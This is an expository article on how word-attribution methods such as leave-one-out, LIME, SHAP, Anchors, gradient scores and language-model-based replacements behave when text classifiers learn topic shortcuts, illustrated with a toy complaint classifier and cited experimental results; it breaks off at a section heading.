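# Reliability of word attributions for text classifiers under topic confounding

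## Word highlights and classifiers that learn the topic

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "abusive" or "not abusive" for a tweet. A word attribution is a score for each word, meant to measure how much that word contributed to the prediction. Software usually shows the scores as colored highlights, darker where the score is higher. Developers and auditors use the highlights to check what a classifier has learned. One problem they look for is a classifier that has learned the topics of its training texts instead of the property that the labels stand for. For example, a detector of fake hotel reviews might respond to the name of the city, or a detector of translated text might respond to the names of Spanish towns.

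### From a text to a label to a highlight

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, describe the computation in two steps. A feature function $g$ turns a sentence $s$ into a list of numbers $x$, and a classification function $f$ turns $x$ into a label. In the simplest case $x$ holds a count for every word in the vocabulary, and a logistic regression computes the probability of the positive label as

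$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\langle \theta, x\rangle}}$$

where $\theta$ contains one weight per word. Training picks the weights that best fit a set of labeled examples. Anyone who wants to know what a word contributed to such a model can multiply its count by its weight.

Neural classifiers, such as those built on the language model BERT, have no single weight for a word because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Attribution methods for these models are called "post-hoc" because they compute their scores after training. Some remove or replace words and record how the prediction changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word.

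Different methods can give the same word quite different scores. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four methods to one sentence and one sentiment classifier. The word "eastwood" received the highest score from one gradient method, the lowest from another, and a middling score from the remaining two. Part of the gap arises because one gradient method takes the length of a vector, which can't be negative, while the other gives both positive and negative scores. A user who sees only the highlight colors can't tell that the methods define their scores differently.

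Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat-map of this kind as a claim about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision. They state the assumption behind this claim, without endorsing it, as the idea that different parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption is harder to defend for words about the same topic, because they tend to occur together.

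### How topic gets into the labels

Topic confounding occurs when a dataset's labels correlate with what its texts are about, but the correlation is not part of the task and would not hold in other data. A topic word, such as a place name, signals a text's subject matter or source rather than the property that the label should capture.

The correlation usually comes from how people collect texts. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that at most about 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample therefore yields few of them, so researchers search for keywords they expect to turn up abuse. The topics associated with those keywords are then overrepresented in the dataset. In the dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined most closely, many tweets are about women as football commentators, and a single author wrote 99% of the racist tweets.

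Topic can also be confounded with emotion in emotion classification. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, point out that researchers gather emotional texts by hashtag, by forum, or by asking volunteers to describe an event that made them feel an emotion such as sadness. Volunteers asked about sadness tend to recall deaths. A classifier that associates funerals with sadness may then label "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral" as sadness, though Wegge and Klinger think pride is the better reading.

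Other datasets take each class from different forums. Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, took posts by people with mental disorders from forums on depression, ADHD and similar conditions, and control posts from forums on politics, sports, bicycle touring and self-confidence. Classifiers reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of up to 99.5% on held-out posts. For a related dataset with the same control forums, Hasan and Saquer argue that the variety of forums prevents topic confounds. The variety does keep any one hobby from identifying the control class, but the other class still has mental illness as its topic, and its common phrases include "my psychiatrist" and "panic attack".

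Whether that amounts to confounding depends on the task. Hasan and Saquer's annotators labeled a post "mental disorder" if it explicitly mentioned mental illness, emotional disturbance or a diagnosis, so a classifier meant to find such posts is supposed to detect the topic. If the task is to detect a disorder from the way a person writes, the topic is a confound, and a classifier that had learned it would fail on a depressed person who posts about cycling.

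Topics can vary over time as well as across forums. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) tracks topics in two English datasets. In one of them, wrestling matches rarely come up in the part that starts on 7 April 2017, so a classifier trained on the earlier part would have learned from a topic that is largely absent later.

A shortcut is a decision rule that a classifier learns from such a correlation and that fails when the data change. Ordinary testing tends to hide shortcuts because developers normally hold out a random part of the same dataset as test data, where the correlation is just as strong. Landeiro and Culotta write in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* that text classification research has often neglected confounding because accuracy barely suffers as long as the confounder's influence stays the same between training and use.

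A classifier that has learned the topic can score lower when the topics change. Wegge and Klinger trained emotion classifiers with one topic left out, then tested them on both that topic and the familiar ones. On a corpus of self-reported events, the average score was 68 for familiar topics and 59 for left-out ones. On fairy tales, and on tweets about political subjects, the gap was only one point. So a correlation between topic and label in the data does not always have a large effect on the model.

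### Three questions about one highlighted word

Suppose that a classifier labels a tweet as abusive and the highlight falls on "football". A reader may take the highlight as an answer to any of these questions:

- Does the word go with the label in this data?
- Does the model rely on the word?
- Should the word count for the task?

In Wiegand and colleagues' dataset, the word "football" is associated with abuse. It ranks third among all words by pointwise mutual information, behind "commentator" in first place. This measure shows how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict.

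Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labeled 70% of them abusive, but manual inspection showed that at most 5% were. This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on sport as a topic, but weaker evidence that it relies on the word "football", because new tweets about football share other vocabulary with those in the dataset.

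And for the task, the word should not count at all, since plenty of people write about football without abusing anyone.

A model relies on a word or topic to the degree that changing it changes the model's output. This reliance can be absent even when the word or topic correlates strongly with a label in the training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied BERT and its relative RoBERTa on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. One pattern in the training data was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high with the pattern as without it. Yet when they had a language model edit the pattern out while keeping the relation between the sentences, they found no sign that either classifier relied on it.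 RoBERTa also ignored three patterns that BERT used, a difference that word counts could not show because both models were trained on the same corpus.

The result of such a test depends on the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested words that go with positive or negative film reviews, again with edits meant to preserve the meaning, and found no reliance on any of the 13 features they could test. The classifier probably does use sentiment words, but an edit that removes one word of praise and keeps the review positive leaves other signs of praise, so the prediction is unlikely to change.

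### Faithful and plausible, misses and false alarms

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for keeping these properties separate and note that an explanation can have either without the other. If a classifier flags an abusive tweet because it mentions football, a highlight on "football" is faithful, even though it looks wrong to most readers. A highlight on an insult in the same tweet would look right but mislead readers about what the model responded to.

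Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They also warn against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it by looking would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

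An unfaithful highlighting method can miss a word that the model relies on, or raise a false alarm by highlighting a word that the model does not rely on. Both errors depend on what the model uses, not on the correct label, so highlighting "football" in the abuse detector is not a false alarm if the model relies on that word, even though it has nothing to do with abuse. Readers can also misinterpret a faithful highlight, for instance by concluding that the model must be broken or that the word must be a sign of abuse.

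Both errors are hard to count in a real model, because no one has a list of the words it relies on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier suggested asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful, because an explanation always simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere.

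### Irrelevant words and words that are needed but not sufficient

People often call a highlighted topic word "spurious". *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that researchers often use the term without a formal definition, and contrasts two views of what it means. On the first view, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because understanding language should take more than one word. On the second, a correlation is spurious only if the word and the label have no direct causal link. The correlation between "not" and negative reviews is spurious on the first view but legitimate on the second.

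Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort such cases with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Take a text with label $y$, in which $w$ is the word of interest and $c$ is everything else. Let $\bar{w}$ stand for any other word in the same place, $Y_w$ for the true label of the text with $w$ in it, and $Y_{\bar{w}}$ for its true label with another word there. The probability of necessity is the chance that the true label would change if another word stood in that place:

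$$PN = P(Y_{\bar{w}} \neq y \mid w, c, y)$$

The probability of sufficiency starts from a text that lacks the word and has a different label, $\bar{y}$. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce $y$:

$$PS = P(Y_w = y \mid \bar{w}, c, \bar{y})$$

The name of a director in a film review normally scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, and a good model should ignore it. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves the review as favorable as before. A good model must use a negation word, which scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Without the "not", a reader cannot tell whether "the differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier sentence, but many sentences contain "not" and contradict nothing.

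Both quantities depend on the context in which a word appears. "Titanic" is irrelevant in most reviews, but in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" the film's name conveys the judgment. Similarly, "not" sometimes makes no difference. If one sentence describes a happy woman and the next has her angrily remarking "This will not work!", the two conflict with or without "not". Joshi and colleagues average over contexts to get one figure per word, and define the word's spuriousness as $1 - PS$. They concede that, taken strictly, this definition may make every word spurious, since context can probably change any word's effect.

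A highlight on a topic word does not by itself show that the classifier is at fault. When Wegge and Klinger deleted the most typical topic words from a corpus of emotional events, the score on topics absent from training fell from 69 to 54, so the deleted words evidently carried information about the emotion too. A mention of a funeral, for example, is evidence of what the writer felt, though not conclusive.

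### Why topic is harder to find than an odd word

Filippova and Ebert report that attribution methods easily find a single meaningless word that experimenters have tied to a label, but that some methods have difficulty identifying a pair of words. A topic involves far more than two words.

In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to guess which of ten languages was the native language of people writing in English on Reddit. Writers often mentioned their own countries, and the words most typical of each language were nearly all geographical or political, with a few exceptions such as "sauna" for Finnish and "bike" for Dutch. Accuracy was 52.5% on posts from the same Europe-related forums as the training data and 25.7% on posts from unrelated forums.

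Kumar and colleagues then masked the most typical words in the test posts. The first 20 words cost the classifier almost 20 points on the familiar forums, and every further batch cost a little more:

| Typical words masked | Accuracy, familiar forums (%) | Accuracy, unrelated forums (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| 20 | 32.8 | 21.0 |
| 50 | 31.6 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 19.7 |
| 200 | 28.5 | 18.7 |

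Masking the last 100 words lowered accuracy on the familiar forums by only 1.6 points, so a typical word among them contributed almost nothing. With 200 words masked, accuracy was still well above the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the remaining accuracy must have come from writing style, which the classifier was supposed to learn, and some probably still came from topic, but masking cannot separate the two.

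Wiegand and colleagues found a similar effect in abusive language detection. When they removed 25 topic words from their dataset and trained a new classifier, the F1 score dropped from 80.5 to 74.7. They had picked the 25 from the 100 words most associated with abuse, and they expected to find more topic words below that arbitrary cutoff.

Some traces of a text's source cannot be listed as words. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), masking the names of conditions lowered a classifier's F1 score for schizophrenia from 0.764 to 0.537, while masking Reddit jargon made almost no difference to its overall score. The second result applies only to the listed jargon, as the paper acknowledges, and does not show whether the model picks up a forum's general style. Ravuru and Srivastava's method has the same limitation because it needs each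 suspect pattern written as an explicit rule that a computer can check, and they say that topic cannot be written that way.

Coloring each word separately can hide a model's reliance on a topic. If ten words in a review suggest that it is about Chicago, a model may rely heavily on that topic but very little on any single word, so a method that tests the words one at a time may highlight none of them.

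Mathematical analysis can establish when that happens by deriving the scores a method must give to words that occur together, but only for models simple enough to write down. Experiments with planted words have a known answer, so researchers can count misses, but the planted shortcuts are much tidier than a real topic. To count false alarms, researchers need words that they have good reason to think the model ignores. Real corpora contain topic in its natural, scattered form, but the correct answer is unknown. Editing the text measures what the model relies on more directly, provided the edit changes nothing else important. Only studies with people can show how readers interpret a highlight, whether or not it is faithful.

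## How perturbation methods score a word

Perturbation methods alter the text and record how the prediction changes. They need no access to the model's internals, so they work on any classifier that returns a number. They differ in which altered copies of the text they make and how they turn the outputs into word scores.

A small example makes the differences easy to check by hand. Suppose that a company trains a classifier to recognize complaints, and that most complaints in its data came from airline passengers. The classifier has learned

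$$f = 0.1 + 0.3\,\text{flight} + 0.3\,\text{gate} + 0.2\,\text{rude}$$

where each word counts as 1 if the text contains it and 0 if not. For the text "flight gate rude" the output is 0.9. "Flight" and "gate" are topic words, and only "rude" expresses a complaint. The classifier is additive, which means that a word adds the same amount whatever other words are present. A faithful method should therefore score the words 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, even though a reader might expect "rude" to come first.

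### Leave-one-out

The simplest method deletes one word and records the drop in the output. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, write the score of word $i$ as

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

where $x$ is the text and $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. Deleting "flight" lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.6, so its score is 0.3. The same subtraction gives 0.3 for "gate" and 0.2 for "rude". A text of $d$ words takes $d+1$ runs of the classifier, which makes this the cheapest perturbation method. Its weakness is that it tests each word only with all the others in place, so it can miss words that duplicate one another.

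### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which deletes many words at once and fits a simple model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does with a text of $d$ distinct words:

1. It draws a random number $s$ between 1 and $d$, picks $s$ of the distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. By default it makes 5,000 such copies.
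2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the label it is explaining.
3. It gives each copy a weight that falls as more words go missing.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present. The coefficients of this model are the word scores.

The weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

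The width $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. With $z_{ij}=1$ if copy $i$ contains word $j$ and 0 otherwise, the fit chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i} \pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes large coefficients. It hardly matters in practice, because $\lambda$ is 1 and the first term sums over thousands of copies.

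For the complaint text there are only seven possible thinned copies:

| Words kept | Output | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| flight, gate, rude (original) | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| flight, gate | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| flight, rude | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| gate, rude | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| flight | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| gate | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| rude | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| none | 0.1 | 0.0003 |

A linear model with intercept 0.1 and coefficients 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 reproduces every output in the table exactly, and no other set of coefficients does. Because the error is zero on every copy, the weights on the copies make no difference. LIME therefore recovers the classifier's own weights, apart from a tiny effect of the penalty.

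Mardaoui and Garreau reach the same result with a more general proof. They show that, with many samples, LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. They also show that for a model that only detects whether one word is present, LIME scores that word 1 and every other word 0. Multiplying these single-word explanations by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 and adding them gives the scores above.

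The match is less exact for a linear model that uses TF-IDF, a common way of counting words that gives rare words more weight and scales every text's vector to the same length. For such a model, the score is roughly 1.36 times the product of the word's coefficient and its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting some words raises the scaled values of the rest. It is about the same for all words, so it doesn't change their ranking.

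A neural classifier is not additive, so the weights and the random draw do affect its word scores. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" in a review had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. Their guarantee that scores stabilize with more samples also weakens quickly as texts get longer. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) is a review devoted entirely to the many LIME variants that researchers have developed to address such problems.

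Users rarely see all the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to $K$ words. They select these words with Lasso, a regression that forces weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the final weights by least squares. With $K=2$, the explanation of the complaint would normally show "flight" and "gate" and leave out "rude". A short list can therefore omit a word that the model relies on.

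### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) defines a word's value as its average effect over all the orders in which words could be added to an empty text. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the equivalent formula over sets of words:

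$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all $M$ words in the text, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

Three words can be added in six orders. "Flight" comes first in two of them and raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4. It comes last in two others and raises the output from 0.6 to 0.9. In the remaining two, it follows either "gate" or "rude" and again adds 0.3. Its average contribution is therefore 0.3, and the same calculation gives 0.3 for "gate" and 0.2 for "rude". These scores match those from leave-one-out, but the two methods can disagree when a word's effect depends on which other words are present.

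Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores and the baseline sum to the model's output (here 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9). Second, an absent word scores zero. Third, if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, that word's score does not fall. These properties concern only arithmetic on the model's outputs, so they do not guarantee that the outputs on thinned texts are meaningful or that a reader will understand the scores.

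An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words, which for 20 words means more than a million runs. One shortcut is to sample some of the orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead fits a linear model as LIME does, but drops the penalty and weights a copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ words by

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes the same method as a linear fit to copies drawn with probabilities proportional to these weights. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete text, which forces the fit to match the classifier's output on both. In a text of 20 words, a copy that lacks one word and a copy that keeps only one word both have a weight of 0.05, while a copy with ten words has a weight of about 0.000001. LIME's default weights are 0.99 for the copy that lacks one word and 0.008 for the copy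 that keeps only one. LIME therefore gives far more relative influence than KernelSHAP to a word's effect in an almost complete text, and far less to its effect when the word is nearly alone.

The agreement on 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 also depends on using the empty text as the baseline. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the model's average output when the words in $S$ are known and the others vary. To compute it, they usually assume features are independent, which topic words are not. For a linear model, the score then becomes the coefficient times the difference between the word's count and its average count. If "flight" occurred in 40% of the company's texts, its score would be $0.3 \times (1-0.4) = 0.18$. The model is the same, but the score now measures the effect of "flight" compared with a typical text instead of an empty one.

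### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, took a different approach, in which the explanation is a rule. An anchor is a set of words that nearly always keeps the prediction the same while the rest of the text varies. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor might be "not" and "bad". Formally, a set $A$ qualifies if

$$P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid z \text{ contains } A\big)\ge 0.95$$

where $f$ now returns a label and $z$ is a random variation of the text $x$. The search starts with no words, adds the most promising one at each step, and stops when the rule is reliable enough. Short rules are preferable because they apply to more texts.

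In the paper, the variations replace words with similar words of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that the released software instead replaces each word outside the anchor with the token "UNK" with probability one half by default.

Suppose the complaint classifier labels a text a complaint if $f$ is at least 0.5. Keeping only "flight" fixed gives the right label in three of the four possible variations, a precision of 75%. The same holds for "gate" and "rude". Any two of the three words guarantee the label, so there are three equally good anchors. The idealized version of the algorithm that Lopardo and colleagues analyze picks one of them at random. It may return "flight" and "rude", although the classifier gives "gate" the same weight as "flight". A word's absence from an anchor is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores it.

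False alarms are less of a problem in theory. Lopardo and colleagues prove that their idealized version never includes a word that the classifier ignores.

They also show that Anchors can leave out a word because the text repeats it. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, but Anchors replaces each occurrence separately. Suppose a fake-review detector flags a review only if it contains both "Chicago" and "luxury". It is not unusual for reviews to repeat a place name, so suppose one contains "Chicago" five times and "luxury" once. With "luxury" fixed, the label changes only if all five mentions of "Chicago" disappear, which happens once in 32 variations. The precision is therefore 97%, so "luxury" alone qualifies as an anchor and the explanation omits "Chicago".

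### Gradient scores

Later experiments often compare perturbation methods with gradient methods, which need access to the model's internals. In the formulas below, $e_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ (the list of numbers that represents it), and $\nabla_{e_i} f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding.

| Method | Score of word $i$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert\nabla_{e_i} f\rVert$ |
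| Gradient times input | $e_i\cdot\nabla_{e_i} f$ |
| Integrated gradients | $(e_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(b+\alpha(e-b)\big)\,d\alpha$ |

Unlike the gradient norm, the other two scores can be negative, which means the word counts against the label. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $b$, such as a row of zeros or mask tokens, to the actual text. If we treat the presence of each word in the complaint example as a number between 0 and 1, all three methods give word scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, because the slope of an additive function is the same everywhere. In a real network the slope varies, and the contributions of different embedding dimensions can cancel out. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, point out that a word that affects the prediction can then score zero.

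### What takes the place of a removed word

For a classifier that only counts words, there is one obvious way to remove a word. A neural classifier's output depends on whether the software deletes the word, replaces it with a token for unknown or masked words, or sets its embedding to zero.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing a word. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on film-review sentiment (the SST-2 dataset) and natural language inference (SNLI), with ten random seeds each, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or made the model's attention skip the removed tokens. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate with embeddings set to zero than with the mask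 token, and RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with deletion than with skipping. They removed the same tokens with each method, so these differences come from the method.

When a language model's guesses filled the gaps, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how normal the altered texts are for the classifier. That measure is doubtful for this method because a fluent guess can introduce new evidence. If the guess for a missing adjective in a favorable review is "terrible", the text reads naturally, but the classifier should change its prediction.

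Hase and colleagues' main objection applies to every method that feeds a classifier texts with words removed or replaced. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model has learned nothing from its data about texts unlike any it saw in training. Its outputs on such texts depend heavily on its random initialization and on other choices that nobody meant to explain. Researchers had often made a different complaint, that a drop in confidence might come from the strangeness of the input and not from the missing word. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing, because for a given trained model the replacement did cause the drop.

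They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, an input that never occurred in training. Every word's score is therefore a comparison with an output that the training data did nothing to determine.

Their remedy is to add thinned copies of the texts to the training data, with the original labels. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on thinned texts by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how good explanations appeared. One common test keeps only the highlighted words and measures how much confidence the model loses. On SNLI, ordinary models lost no confidence when given the best sets of words from a random search, while the retrained models lost about 15 points. Small sets of words had apparently looked sufficient partly because ordinary models can be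 very confident about fragments.

Retraining on texts with words removed is of limited use to someone auditing a finished classifier, because it produces a different model. It might also strengthen a topic shortcut. If "rude" is removed from a complaint but the label stays the same, the classifier has to learn the label from the remaining words, which may be "flight" and "gate". Hase and colleagues' experiments do not address this possibility.

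How serious the objection is depends on how much a method removes. Pham and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on film reviews, on e-SNLI (a version of SNLI with human explanations) and on MultiRC, a reading test with passages of about 300 tokens:

| Change to the text | Film reviews | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT's guess | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
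| About half deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

The first row suggests that leave-one-out copies are not unusual enough to reduce the classifiers' accuracy much. Accuracy falls far more on LIME's copies, though some of that drop must come from missing information, since even an ideal reader would misjudge some reviews with half the words removed.

### Replacing a word with a language model's guess

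Kim and colleagues proposed to avoid unnatural texts by averaging over plausible replacements, a method they call input marginalization. They mask a word and let BERT estimate the probability of each word $\tilde{x}_i$ that could fill the gap. The output "without" the word is then

$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(y\mid \tilde{x}_i,x_{-i})\;p(\tilde{x}_i\mid x_{-i})$$

The score is the difference between the log-odds of the label $y$ for the original text and for this average. To save time, Kim and colleagues drop candidates with a probability below 0.00001. That leaves 791 of the 30,522 candidates on average, and the resulting scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full sum.

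In their example, a classifier rates the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with an empty token lowers the probability to 0.890, as if the comma mattered. Replacing it with "a", which makes a more natural sentence, gives 0.977.

On film reviews, Kim and colleagues found that input marginalization gave words people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when words were replaced with zeros. They also replaced the highest-scored words one by one with words sampled from BERT's predictions and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower area means the method found words that mattered more to the prediction. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for zeros.

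Pham and colleagues reproduced this last result but showed that the test favors the method. It replaces words with BERT's guesses, just as input marginalization does. When they deleted the words instead, plain leave-one-out did better:

| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT's guess | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
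| e-SNLI | BERT's guess | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Lower is better, and on both datasets the winner is the method that removes words in the same way as the test.

More important for topic words is a defect in the formula itself. Suppose that the language model gives the original word a probability $q$, and let $\bar{f}$ be the classifier's average output over the other candidates. Measured in probabilities instead of log-odds, the score is

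$$f(x)-\big[q\,f(x)+(1-q)\,\bar{f}\,\big]=(1-q)\big(f(x)-\bar{f}\,\big)$$

If the context makes a word nearly certain, $1-q$ is close to zero, and so is the score, however much the classifier relies on the word. In the complaint example, suppose a language model fills the gap in "flight ___ rude" with "gate" 90% of the time, and otherwise with words the classifier ignores. The score of "gate" then falls from 0.3 to 0.03. If the model predicts "rude" only 5% of the time, "rude" still scores 0.19 and looks over six times as important as "gate", although the classifier gives it less weight.

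Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top prediction for a masked word was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. For words that people had marked as important, the figures were 41%, 43% and 69%. When the top prediction was correct, BERT gave it an average probability above 0.8, which limits the word's score to less than 0.2 on average. They did not report figures for topic words, but the surrounding words usually help to predict a word related to the text's subject, and longer texts provide more context.

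The same defect may explain a result that Kim and colleagues count in favor of their method. After they trained the guessing model further on film reviews, the score of "film" in their examples dropped from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard this as an improvement, since neither word should affect sentiment. But the classifier, and therefore its reliance on these words, had not changed. The guessing model had learned to assign "film" a higher probability in film reviews.

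In Pham and colleagues' other tests, leave-one-out mostly did better than input marginalization or no differently. When they replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers, 71% of leave-one-out scores on film reviews changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalization, which suggests that input marginalization depends less on the classifier. They also deleted the 10% of words each method scored highest from all texts and trained new classifiers. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with leave-one-out and to 76.2% with input marginalization, a small but significant difference. The five other retraining comparisons showed no significant difference. Retraining is indirect evidence, since it shows which words carry information about the label, not which words the original classifier used.

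BERT's guesses did help LIME, which removes many words at once, on the retraining test. After the top 20% of words were deleted, accuracy was 72.2% when BERT's guesses replaced the missing words in LIME's copies and 75.3% with ordinary LIME. Agreement with human highlights did not improve. The original words are probably harder for BERT to guess when half the context is missing, so the defect may do less damage there.

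### Rewriting the text with a large language model

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, to fill the gaps that LIME leaves in a text. They choose which words to mask in each copy, and the model fills only the masked places. It writes 20 copies per text, half meant to preserve the classifier's label and half meant to change it. A linear fit then gives the word scores, as in LIME.

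Keeping the unmasked words fixed is meant to avoid a problem with LLiMe, an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase freely. A paraphrase can change vocabulary, grammar and tone together, so a linear model cannot separate their effects.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers, using 50 texts from each of three datasets. They measured how well the scores distinguished words that people had marked as reasons for the label from other words. A value of 1 is perfect, and random scores would give 0.5.

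| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP variant | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM ranked first on all three datasets, but the ranking was based on agreement with human highlights, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. A method would lose points for correctly highlighting a topic word that the classifier used. LIME-LLM also tends to favor plausible words because it preferentially masks words expected to matter, such as strong sentiment words. The classifier had labeled all 150 texts correctly, so the test excluded the errors that a shortcut would cause.

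LIME systematically ranked the marked words low, with a value of 0.255. Noise from broken text alone should give values near 0.5, so something else must be involved, perhaps the way the comparison treats the sign of a score.

### Classifiers built on large language models

In LIME-LLM, a large language model writes the altered texts, but the classifier it explains is a much smaller BERT. Mihaila and colleagues list generative models among the cases they have not tested. In principle, perturbation methods also apply to a large language model that classifies texts by following a prompt. The software keeps the instructions fixed, alters only the text to be classified, and uses the probability of the label as $f$. If the provider does not reveal probabilities, the software can instead use the share of repeated answers that give the label, though this takes more runs. Gradient methods require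 access to the model's internals. Researchers have also adapted perturbation methods to models that generate text. Examples that Mihaila and colleagues mention include MExGen, which extends the LIME approach, and SyntaxShap, which uses the grammatical structure of a sentence to decide which words to combine when estimating Shapley values.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. For a text of 200 words, leave-one-out needs 201 runs of the classifier and LIME, by default, needs 5,000. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) try to avoid these runs by training a small network to predict LIME or SHAP scores from the classifier's internal representation of each word. They trained it on about 400 sentences per class and report about 92% agreement with the original methods and explanations roughly 100 times faster. The classifier they call a large language model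 is a fine-tuned BERT with about 110 million parameters, and the approach would not work for a model whose internals are hidden. Since the network learns to imitate LIME or SHAP, it will probably also miss the topic words that they miss.

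## What mathematical analysis predicts when topic words occur together

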